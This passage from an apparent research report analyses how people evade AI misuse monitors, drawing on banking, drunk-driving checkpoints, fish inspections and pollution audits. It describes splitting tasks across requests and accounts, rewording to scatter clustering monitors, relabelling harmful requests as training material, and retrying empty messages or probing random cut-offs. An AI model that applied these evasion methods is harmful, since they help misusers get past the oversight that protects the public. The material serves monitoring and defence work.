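The benchmark also checks whether a monitor raises its first flag after the agent first commits to harmful action but before the goal is completed. In one example, the agent agrees to send a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt innocent work, and one at message 71 would come too late. All the monitors were poor at flagging split tasks within this window, even though some had an overall AUC of about 0.95.

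Banks can tolerate a slower warning than AI providers can, because their records of a deposit still exist a month later and the authorities may be able to seize the money, whereas an AI provider can't take back an answer.

### Linking accounts

These monitors need to know which requests come from the same user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume a stable account and acknowledge that a determined evader could rotate between several. They argue that creating new accounts takes time and money, that rotation may look unusual, and that providers could adopt identity checks like those banks use.

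A provider can try to link accounts through shared payment cards, devices, network addresses or working hours. If it misses a link, a task split across those accounts still looks like unrelated requests. If it links strangers by mistake, their harmless requests may look like parts of one plot. A reseller's account causes the same problem without any linking mistake, since dozens of customers may share it.

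Even a very accurate linking rule produces many false links when applied across many accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in a billion would create about 500 false links.

Another approach is to group requests by content, whoever sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in four steps:

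1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. Software converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system places it in a group with similar requests from all users.
4. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

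The last step is slow but rare, so about 99% of requests see almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false-positive rate, an ordinary monitor caught 55%. Both did better with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one. The new monitor's advantage shrinks as the harmless traffic grows, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

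The false-positive rate is also high for a system that blocks requests, so such a monitor would be better suited to silent review.

Six testers who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They could delay a review by changing the vocabulary of their requests, which scattered the requests among several groups. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several nearby groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it had not been designed to catch, because testers kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching user IDs.

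However, behavioural patterns can't always substitute for knowing who a user is. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that tracking past requests doesn't work when a provider cannot tie them to one actor. They also conclude that reliable identity links or a cost for new identities would help, but would somewhat reduce access and privacy.

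### Sharing between companies

When an evader divides a task between two companies, each sees only half the history. US banks can address this under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets registered institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 6,100 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN, and 48,223 SARs that year mentioned such sharing. That is about 1% of all SARs, so most reports apparently rely on what one institution could see, even though sharing is legal.

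Online platforms also share some evidence. Since 2023, Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, has let companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their rules. Companies treat a signal they receive as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

AI providers could share account details in the same way, or only descriptions of a technique. Account details are more useful for finding a banned user who has moved to another provider, as OpenAI showed when it alerted Anthropic to one. But one provider's mistake could then lock an innocent person out of several services. Descriptions of techniques carry less risk for individuals, though they help less when the user's requests look ordinary.

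### The cost in privacy

Behavioural detection requires records about everyone, because nobody knows beforehand whose history will matter. In the United States, more than 12,000 authorised staff at 432 agencies can search the reports that financial institutions file. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has filed a SAR on them, so an innocent person can't correct the record. Wealth and status don't prevent false reports. Takáts mentions one about Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

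Conversations with an AI model can reveal much more than bank deposits do, including illnesses, legal troubles and business plans. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, so a patient evader can spread a task over a longer period than the record covers. A provider could store less text by keeping only the most suspicious requests, as the 2025 benchmark did, but those may be the ones a user would least like a stranger to read.

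### Mimicry and fresh identities

Evaders can learn to look normal. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 harmless AI agents and 10 that tried to defraud them. A monitoring model read each agent's public posts and comments, gave the agent a risk score and banned it if the score was above a cut-off. In the main test with one model playing the fraudsters, this cut the share of harmless agents who lost money from 15% to 3%.

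The fraudsters could then adapt over five rounds of bans, each of which removed 20% of the malicious agents. After each ban, the survivors saw what the banned agent had posted in public and changed their own behaviour. The monitor's recall, the share of malicious agents it identified, fell from about 90% to about 75%. The monitor banned no harmless agents.

That loss is moderate, and the monitor remained useful. But real evaders can adapt for much longer than five rounds, and 100 harmless agents are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

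The agents that escaped detection mixed fraud with ordinary activity. One posted mainly about art and charity, with occasional urgent requests for money and an advertisement for a get-rich-quick course. The monitor detected the inconsistency but classified the agent as harmless. Its cut-off was deliberately high to protect honest users, which also made it easier for fraudsters to go undetected.

Mimicry is easier when a behavioural system looks for one exact pattern. *The Shape of Deceit* (Butvinik, Yakobi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of moving money to the same recipient. Several accounts can pay into a central one that forwards the total, or the money can pass along a chain of accounts. A template for the first arrangement would miss the second, although both serve the same purpose. The paper proposes matching what a set of transfers achieves instead of its shape. The proposal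 is conceptual, and judging purpose is much harder than matching a template, since honest companies also collect money in one account and pass it on.

Mimicry at least puts some burden on the evader. A launderer who deposits only what a real restaurant could earn needs a restaurant and can't launder more than its size allows. A fraudster who surrounds each harmful request with 99 harmless ones has to pay for 100 requests, though software can write the harmless ones.

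Using a new identity is often easier, because it has no history. Providers can give new accounts lower limits until they have built up a record. This slows an evader who depends on replacement accounts, but it also inconveniences every honest new user. Lower limits do little against a thief who takes over an old account, because it already has the owner's ordinary history. A sudden change in behaviour may reveal the thief, but if he changes it slowly enough, the baseline will adjust to him.

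## Randomised inspection and random review

Random inspection can catch evaders who mimic normal behaviour or use fresh accounts, because it selects some cases no matter how ordinary they look. Someone who has learned everything a provider's software flags still can't tell whether a reviewer will open their next session.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose each session has a chance *p* of close review. The chance of escaping review once is 1 − *p*, so the chance of at least one review in *n* sessions is

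1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each session has a 2% chance of being randomly reviewed, someone with a single session will probably escape review, but someone with 100 sessions has an 87% chance of at least one review. Splitting a task across more sessions therefore increases the chance of review, even though it helps evaders stay under a fixed threshold.

The formula gives the chance of review, but reviewers can miss misuse. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of discovery falls to 1% per session and 63% over 100 sessions. Random review works much better if the reviewer then reads the rest of the account's history, since one fragment of a split task may look innocent.

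An evader can also spread the 100 sessions over 20 accounts. Each account then has five sessions and a 9.6% chance of review. Reviewers will probably still open at least one account, but on average they will open only about two, and the evader keeps the other 18.

If a provider reviews 2% of sessions at random, a review always ends in a ban, and a new account costs $20, the expected loss is 40 cents per session, which would deter almost nobody. The expected loss rises to $100 per session if the provider has verified the user's identity and a ban costs that person $5,000 in lost work. Random review therefore deters people only if the penalty still applies after they change identity, or if the provider can link their accounts.

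An evader who keeps each $20 account until it is banned gets 50 sessions from it on average, which works out to $0.40 per session. Discarding each account after five sessions costs at least $4 per session, but it leaves a reviewer no more than five sessions to find in any one account.

### Random screening of cryptocurrency trades

Random checks could also replace the screening threshold that cryptocurrency customers avoided by trading just below it. Nershi proposes screening trades at random, with a probability that depends on their size. A launderer moving a large sum might escape screening a few times but would face a high cumulative risk of being screened.

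Nershi does not specify the probabilities, but the right formula would make splitting pointless. Suppose an exchange screens a trade of *x* dollars with probability

*p*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*/50,000).

A trade of *x* dollars escapes screening with probability *e*^(−*x*/50,000), so a $990 trade has a 2% chance of being screened, a $10,000 trade 18% and a $95,000 trade 85%. A launderer who splits $95,000 into 96 trades of about $990 still has an 85% chance of having at least one screened. Multiplying the trades' escape probabilities adds their amounts in the exponent, so the chance of escaping every screening depends only on the total traded.

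Nershi did not test the proposal, and it has the same weakness as random review of throwaway accounts. If the exchange asks for documents before completing a trade, a launderer can cancel and try again under another name. To prevent this, the exchange would have to report cancelled trades or make new accounts harder to open.

### The inspection game

Game theorists explain the value of unpredictability with a simple game. An inspector decides whether to check, and another person decides at the same time whether to break a rule. If the inspector always checks, the other person follows the rule and the checks waste money, but if the inspector never checks, the other person breaks it. Neither policy is stable, so both sides choose partly by chance.

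Let *G* be the gain from breaking the rule and *f* the penalty if the inspector checks. Breaking the rule is worthwhile as long as *G* > *pf*, so the offender is indifferent when

*p* = *G*/*f*.

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *H* the harm that it prevents when there is a violation. The inspector is indifferent when the share of people who break the rule is

*v* = *c*/*H*.

If a person gains $50 by breaking the rule and the penalty is $1,000, the inspector checks 5% of the time. If a check costs $20 and prevents $2,000 of harm, 1% of people break the rule. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of checks but leave the 1% unchanged, because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits.

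An inspector who can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 5% of the time, and who keeps that promise, does better because violators can then expect to lose from every violation. The promise is hard to keep because the checks will then find almost nothing and look like an obvious place to save money.

The basic game leaves out hiding and learning. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019) summarises two models that include them. In a 1989 model by Mookherjee and Png, random audits beat fixed ones when audits are costly and people can hide what they do. In a 2016 model by Okat, random audits are better even when audits cost nothing. Okat's model also implies that fewer audits may deter better, because each audit gives people a chance to learn how the auditor works.

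### When announced inspection works better

Unpredictable inspections can fail when there are too few of them. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses speeding drivers to explain when schools should tell students what an exam will cover. If learning is hard for the students, he recommends announcing the exact requirements, because the incentive has to be concentrated to have any effect.

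Suppose the police have ten patrols for 100 roads, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, the expected fine is $20 on every road. Secrecy therefore makes a driver who gains $15 from speeding slow down everywhere, but it doesn't deter a driver who gains $30. Announcing the ten patrolled roads would at least make the second driver slow down on those ten.

The police could do better still by announcing that they will patrol ten roads chosen at random from a list of 66. The chance of meeting a patrol on a listed road is about 15%, so the expected fine is just over $30, which is enough to deter that driver on all 66 roads. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005)* reaches the related conclusion that occasional, randomly timed bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

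Concentration has an obvious cost when offenders can move. A driver in a hurry might simply take one of the 34 unlisted roads.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested whether drivers move. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state police, who had rarely checked drivers for alcohol. A pilot in 2010 covered 40 police stations, and the main phase in 2011 covered 183 stations serving about 30 million people.

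At each station, the police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned each station to one of three groups. One group held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week. Another rotated among the three places on random days, and a control group held no extra checkpoints. Checks ran from 7 pm to 10 pm, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

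The table shows the change in night-time accidents and deaths relative to the control stations, during the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | No significant change | No significant change |

The figures of 17% and 25% are averages over all the stations with checkpoints, as the results section of Banerjee and colleagues' paper shows. They are often cited as the effect of rotating checkpoints because the abstract describes them that way. The effect of rotation on accidents was about twice as large as the abstract suggests. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research network that supported the trial, confirms this reading but puts the effects of rotation at 29% for accidents and 30% for deaths. It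 covers only the 183 stations of the main phase, which may explain the difference.

The evidence on accidents is stronger than the evidence on deaths. The fall in deaths at rotating stations narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and so does the estimated advantage of rotating over fixed checkpoints in saving lives. The accident records also don't show who had been drinking.

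Arrests suggest that the fixed checkpoints failed because drivers could avoid a single road. The more often police checked the same place, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. When police rotated among three places, nightly arrests did not fall in this way, even though two of the places were expected to be worse for catching drunk drivers. Drivers apparently had no good way to avoid all three roads.

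However, not all drunk drivers switched to the next-best road. In the week after the campaign, police held one last check at the second-best place in each area. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas with rotating checkpoints than in control areas, and 32% fewer in areas with fixed ones. Police in the fixed areas had never checked that road before, but drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road may have assumed that the second was also being watched. The effect in the fixed areas lasted only about 39 days. Only 60% of stations carried out the last check.

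The checkpoints also put off sober drivers. Traffic on the checked roads fell by more than drunk drivers could account for, since they probably made up only 2–3% of it. Some of the sober drivers may have lacked a licence, and some may have wanted to avoid the delay.

### How quickly drivers learned

Banerjee and colleagues also built a model of how drivers learn. A driver's belief about a road depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the expected chance of a checkpoint is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After meeting a checkpoint, the driver revises this to

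(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

Suppose two drivers both expect a 10% chance of meeting a checkpoint. One has little experience, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, and meeting a single checkpoint raises their estimate to 55%. The other has long experience, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 90, and meeting one raises their estimate only to 10.9%. On the most popular road, Rajasthan's drivers were much more like the first driver, so they learned very fast.

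The best strategy depends on what people already believe. The researchers' simulations favoured a 100-day campaign for the drivers they studied, who had to learn that police were checking all the roads. For drivers who already knew how such campaigns work, the simulations favoured 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) found that announcing a campaign would by itself deter these drivers completely. This result comes only from a simulation, but it supports Lazear's argument that announcing inspections can sometimes work better than keeping them secret.

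### Fish inspections in Chile

Besides moving to another road, evaders can avoid an inspector by hiding their goods, as fish sellers in Chile learned to do. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it breeds. A later version of *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports on 2015 tests of ways to enforce the ban.

The sellers work in groups that rotate among several street markets during the week. The trial covered all 106 groups in five regions, excluding those in the city of Santiago. Inspectors visited 83 of them and could confiscate illegal fish and impose a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The trial randomised whether the visits followed a regular timetable and whether they took place once or twice a week. To measure the results, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers, who made about 900 visits and asked for hake even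 when none was on display.

The table shows the change in the share of stalls willing to sell hake in any form, relative to groups with neither inspections nor a publicity campaign.

| Inspection schedule | Change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

Unpredictable visits worked significantly better than predictable ones (*p* = 0.036). This may be because sellers under the regular timetable tended to keep selling at the markets and on the days that inspectors skipped. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the fisheries service chose which markets in a group to visit and did not choose them at random.

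The gap between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28), so the trial does not show that frequent inspection backfires. But sellers did learn from visits. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to accept this claim. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks, and after a fourth visit almost all did.

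A simple model shows why the tricks matter. Suppose selling hake earns $20 and the fine is $200. A seller who displays it openly should stop once the chance of a visit exceeds 10%. If hiding the fish costs $5 in lost custom and prevents 70% of fines, the expected profit is

20 − 5 − 200 × 0.3 × *p*,

which stays positive until the chance of a visit reaches 25%. An inspection therefore has two opposing effects, because it makes the seller expect more visits but also reveals what inspectors overlook. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspection was less effective for a while as sellers learned, but more effective in the long run, once they had little left to discover.

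Evasion tactics also spread to sellers whom inspectors did not visit. Four percent of those within ten kilometres of an inspected market hid or froze their hake, and none of those further away did.

A publicity campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake reduced sales by about 13 points, and sellers had no reason to hide fish from customers. The government later expanded the campaign.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

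A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows the limits of choosing targets at random. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that the trial covered 960 heavily polluting industrial plants. The state regulator continued to inspect the 479 comparison plants as it saw fit. The other 481 plants received extra, randomly assigned visits to bring them up to the legal minimum number of inspections. Each of these plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

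The extra visits doubled the rate of inspection but only slightly improved compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suggest that the visits went to the wrong plants, because the visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year.

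Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues then used a model to compare random visits with the same number of targeted visits. They estimated that targeted visits would reduce pollution three times as much. This result is simulated, but it fits the weak results of the extra visits. The regulator's targeting had this advantage even though its information about which plants polluted was poor.

The result is consistent with those from Rajasthan and Chile. A factory can't change its location or name every week, so its past pollution is a useful guide to where to look. In Rajasthan, the police used their local knowledge to choose three promising places, and only the choice among them was random. Inspectors can target the most likely offenders and still keep the timing unpredictable.

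### How far to favour likely offenders

Inspectors should check people more often if they are more likely to be offenders, but perhaps less often than one would expect. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press considers a search for one offender among many people, such as airport passengers. Inspectors pick people at random and keep no record of whom they have checked.

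Let *pⱼ* be the chance that person *j* is the offender and *qⱼ* the chance that a given check falls on that person. If *j* is the offender, inspectors need 1/*qⱼ* checks on average, so the overall average is

Σ *pⱼ*/*qⱼ*.

If inspectors check everyone equally, each *qⱼ* is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people, and the average is *N*. If they check in proportion to suspicion, *qⱼ* = *pⱼ*, so each term equals 1 and the average is again *N*. Profiling in proportion to suspicion is therefore no better than ignoring suspicion, because inspectors keep checking the same suspicious but innocent people.

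The average is smallest when *qⱼ* is proportional to the square root of *pⱼ*, so someone who is 100 times as suspicious should face 10 times as many checks.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, ten of whom share a 50% chance of including the offender. The other 990 share the remaining 50%.

| Method | Share of checks on the ten suspects | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1% | 1,000 |
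| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 1,000 |
| Square root of suspicion | 9% | 600 |
| In order of suspicion, once each | Checks all ten first | 256 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on inspectors having no records. If they can remember whom they have checked, they should go down the list in order, which Press uses as the standard of perfect efficiency.

Press also considers offenders whom inspectors may fail to recognise. If a check exposes offender *j* with probability *sⱼ*, the best selection probability is proportional to √(*pⱼ*/*sⱼ*). An offender who is half as suspicious as another but also half as easy to recognise should be checked just as often. This result assumes that suspicion is accurate and that offenders don't react. If offenders know which groups inspectors check most, they can recruit people from other groups.

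### What an AI provider should leave to chance

Software can score every conversation cheaply, so a provider has little reason to score only a random sample. Random selection becomes useful for steps that the provider can't afford to apply to everyone, such as human review and identity checks.

Even a low rate of human review needs a lot of staff. A provider with 1,000,000 conversations a day would have to read 20,000 of them to review 2%. At five minutes each, that would take about 208 reviewers working eight hours a day. If 100 of the million conversations are misuse, the reviewers would read about two of those a day and nearly 20,000 innocent conversations. That would also be a large loss of privacy for users.

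Most reviews should therefore go to suspicious conversations. In the earlier invented example, a classifier scored 10,000 requests, of which 100 were misuse. If reviewers read the 100 requests with the highest scores, they would find about 72 cases of misuse. The square-root rule would find only about 22 because it spreads the reviews widely. That spread suits inspectors who keep no records, but a provider can record which requests its staff have read.

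If a provider reviews only the highest-scoring requests, an evader who stays below the cutoff is never reviewed. The provider could instead use 80 of its 100 reviews on the highest scores and choose the other 20 at random from the rest. Reviewers would find about 64 cases instead of 72, but every other request would have a 0.2% chance of review, so an evader who sent 100 of them would have an 18% chance of being reviewed at least once. Whether that is worth missing eight cases depends on how many evaders have learned to stay below the cutoff and how much a ban would hurt them.

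Random review also helps a provider measure what its classifier misses, just as the random visits in Gujarat showed how well the regulator chose its targets. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that the classifier passed and find no misuse, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. That limit is of little use for rare misuse, because it still allows for up to 1,000 cases in a million conversations. Lowering it to ten cases in a million would take about 300,000 reviews. A provider could use another AI model for most of this reading, though that model may miss the same misuse as the classifier.

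Random identity checks tend to miss short-lived accounts. If a provider checks 1% of accounts each month, an account that lasts a year has an 11% chance of being checked, while one that lasts a week will almost certainly escape. With ten million users, the provider would also ask 100,000 people a month for identification, nearly all of them honest. Checking accounts at random just before they use a risky feature would catch more of the short-lived ones.

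The AI safeguards described in earlier sections mostly select cases for review because they look suspicious. The argument for adding random review is based on theory and on experiments with drivers and fish sellers, who could not replace their identities as easily as AI users can.

### Why a random block can help an evader

A provider could also choose between two classifiers at random, but this makes sense only if it can't afford to run both. Suppose each classifier has a weakness that the other lacks. If the provider always uses the same one, an evader who knows its weakness always succeeds. If it chooses by a coin toss each time, any one attack succeeds only half the time. Running both would stop both attacks.

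A visible random block also encourages people to try again. Suppose a provider replaces its fixed cut-off of 0.8 with one drawn at random between 0.7 and 0.9 for each request. The fixed cut-off would always block a request that scores 0.85. The random one lets it through 25% of the time, so an evader who sends the same request five times has a 76% chance of getting an answer.

By the cumulative formula, each further attempt now raises the evader's chance of success, because the evader needs to get through only once, whereas under silent review the evader has to escape every time. The random cut-off also makes probing more informative. By repeating a request, the evader can estimate its score from the share of attempts that succeed, and so tell whether a small change in wording helped. With a fixed cut-off, the evader learns only whether the score was above or below the line.

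A provider could prevent simple retries by drawing one random cut-off for each account and keeping it. An attack that worked on one account would fail on some others, which would make shared methods less reliable. But about a quarter of accounts would still allow a request that scores 0.85, so an evader who can open five accounts has the same 76% chance of finding one that allows it.

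## What the evidence predicts for AI misuse

Much of the evidence from banks, customs and policing should apply to AI, because people who evade a misuse classifier weigh the same gains, penalties, expense and effort as people who evade a cash report. But AI differs from banking in several ways that affect the predictions.

Evading a misuse classifier carries a much smaller penalty than structuring cash deposits to avoid a report. Structuring is a crime, whereas someone who evades a classifier usually risks only losing an account. Police can arrest a fraudster for the fraud, but generally not for rewording a request. A user whose request is blocked also has more reason to try again, because he gets nothing from it, whereas a launderer whose deposit is reported has still banked his money.

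A bank can apply a cash reporting threshold by counting the money, but an AI provider has to judge whether a request is harmful. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know every harmful intention in advance, so nobody can give a monitor a complete list. This leaves users room to argue that a request is harmless. A customer can't change the size of a $9,500 deposit by describing it differently, but a user may get a phishing email past a monitor by calling it training material.

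Unlike dollars, which are worth the same at every bank, AI models differ in ability. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measure how much a guarded model helps an evader as the share of harmful tasks the evader completes with it minus the share a weak, unguarded model completes alone. This difference may be close to zero for a simple phishing email, but it was large for the hard questions in their benchmark.

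Probing an AI misuse detector also takes much less effort than probing a bank's. A launderer who wants to find a bank's alert threshold has to make real deposits, but software can send thousands of trial requests to an AI system overnight.

### Six predictions

Most of these differences make evasion easier than in banking. The main exception is when no other model is good enough for the task. The percentages below are rough estimates of how likely a good study is to support each prediction.

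| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Most casual misusers stop after a block, while those with more at stake switch | 80% | Casual users return or move as often as organised groups |
| Where a provider reviews each request alone, evaders spread tasks over requests and accounts | 90% | Split tasks make up no larger share of misuse there than where the provider reads whole histories |
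| Stated purposes drift towards permitted ones | 80% | Malicious users claim permitted purposes no more often after a block than before |
| Misuse moves to the most capable unmonitored model, so a block gains roughly the capability gap | 60% | Misuse that needs a blocked ability is still rare a year after open-weight models match it |
| Visible refusals help evaders learn faster | 85% | Evaders who see refusals take as long to find a working method as those under silent review |
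| A stricter cut-off mainly burdens honest users near the line | 85% | Most of the newly blocked requests turn out to be misuse |

### Who stops and who switches

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users sent another message after a refusal. A model that receives almost the same prompt twice may refuse once and answer once, so chance partly decides who gets a refusal. Kireyev used this to compare similar users, some of whom were refused and some answered, in the logs of 15 older models. The comparison included only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

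The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

This is only weak evidence that casual misusers give up. Someone who ends a conversation may have lost interest or opened another chatbot, and many of the prompts were probably harmless. The differences between groups are more informative. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points among its general users but by only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. In a similar sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the written follow-ups to a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

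Cybercrime forums offer evidence about people who do intend harm. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analysed 3,202 threads and found that users were increasingly frustrated by the safeguards on mainstream models. Since late 2024, jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. They conclude that safeguards do make misuse harder for beginners, who also found ready-made hacking scripts more useful than AI-written code.

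Forums reveal little about states and organised gangs, and a criminal with a good method has reason to keep quiet about it. The evidence that high stakes lead evaders to switch comes from the Philippine tariffs and from cases such as the smear campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT. This evidence is better at showing that high stakes lead to switching than at showing what share of evaders switch.

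### Splitting and relabelling

The prediction about splitting has the most support, because launderers, importers and AI users have all done it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that splitting tended to help most against the models that refused direct requests most often. A provider that makes per-request safeguards stricter therefore also gives evaders more reason to split.

Whether misusers spread work over several accounts should likewise depend on enforcement. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, as well as requests for help with evading bans. But on X in January 2026, most users had little reason to hide behind a new account, because its chatbot Grok was carrying out simple requests to undress people in photographs. *Grok’d*, a quick analysis by the research organisation CIR, found that only six of the 20 heaviest users had joined in 2025, and the top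 users included several older accounts.

Relabelling is just as well documented. The hackers posed as security testers, and the virus researchers began to describe their work as a loss of function. People also relabel the models they share. After one site banned image models of real people, users posted copies elsewhere under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They kept a separate website where others could look up what each file was.

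This prediction is less certain because honest users also change how they describe their work. A security researcher may mention the owner's permission only after a refusal. More claims of authorised testing would therefore not show that evasion had increased unless reviewers checked a sample of them.

### How much time a block gains

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to its abilities, argues Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. In this model, a person finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ*, so the chance of still being without one after time *t* is

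*e*^(−*λt*),

and the average wait is 1/*λ*. If several independent routes exist, their rates add up.

Suppose a hacking group would wait six months on average for a good enough open-weight model and need three months on average to find a reliable reseller. The combined rate is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 per month, so the average wait for whichever comes first is two months. The capability gap, which was four to seven months for hacking in 2026, is therefore closer to a maximum than to a typical delay. The gap is also measured from the guarded model's release. If it is six months and the provider blocks a user four months after the release, the block delays that user by about two months.

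The delay is longer when a model that matches another on a benchmark does worse in a real attack. Forum users in the study by Hughes and colleagues had turned to jailbreaks for offline models, but these models were slower, needed more computing power and generally gave much poorer results.

Enough open models for misuse already exist. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 that people had made or altered to produce harmful content. It is more doubtful that misuse will go to the most capable of them. A fraudster may prefer a weaker model that runs on a laptop, or a hosted service with light safeguards, so this prediction has the lowest confidence.

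### What refusals teach

Some GPT-3.5 Turbo users in Kireyev's data had learned to exploit randomness in the model's responses. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% of follow-ups elsewhere. An empty message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to provide. A random cut-off would create the same retry problem by design.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Attackers who could retry and learn from visible decisions succeeded almost every time, compared with about half the time for those who never changed their approach.

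Recent jailbreaks have soon stopped working, which suggests that providers learn too and now close many gaps shortly after users find them. Visible refusals can therefore help evaders learn faster without increasing total misuse, if the provider retrains its classifier quickly enough.

### Honest users near the line

Evaders can reword their requests to score below a stricter cut-off, but honest users have less reason to expect a block and less practice at avoiding one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the same pattern in academic publishing, where sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users are still wrongly flagged.

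People whose requests fall close to a misuse detector's threshold often have a serious reason for asking. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on people who used chatbots for mental-health support and felt that the models had mistaken them for a risk. In one case, the model treated a comment about how alcohol affects people as they age as a request for medical advice. Some felt insulted or watched. One said the model should have asked what they meant before refusing.

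The prediction applies when a provider moves the cut-off of an existing classifier. A better classifier can block more misuse while blocking fewer honest requests.

### Has anyone measured displacement between AI providers?

No published study appears to have followed blocked users from one AI provider to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited, and that developers vary widely in what they share. The closest measurements are of AI-made sexual images of real people, which leave public traces.

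In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors and later deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, a larger platform. That is up to a tenth of the total, but the true share that survived must be higher because the count leaves out copies on other sites and private computers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) also notes that a ban can't recall models people have already downloaded. Nobody reported how often people used the copies.

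Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the closure of MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sharing such images. The site shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing them. For each of three other forums, they estimated what would have happened to the deepfake section without these two events by combining sections with different content into a mix that had tracked it before the bill passed.

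Activity rose above that estimate on all three. One forum gained 737 posts a week, and another gained 103 in its section for AI-generated images. A 4chan board used mostly to request fakes gained about 3,300.

The rise is convincing evidence that activity did not fall overall, but weaker evidence of displacement. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users could hardly account for the whole increase. Activity on the first forum had begun to diverge in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for much of April and had too few comparison boards for its result to reach the usual standard of significance. AI images may also have been growing faster than other content for reasons unrelated to the closure.

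Traffic to "nudifier" websites, which digitally remove clothes from people in photographs, is also consistent with displacement. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney announced the closure of 10 such sites (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*). By October, ten leading sites had over 10 million visits a month, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of this traffic came from the closed sites.

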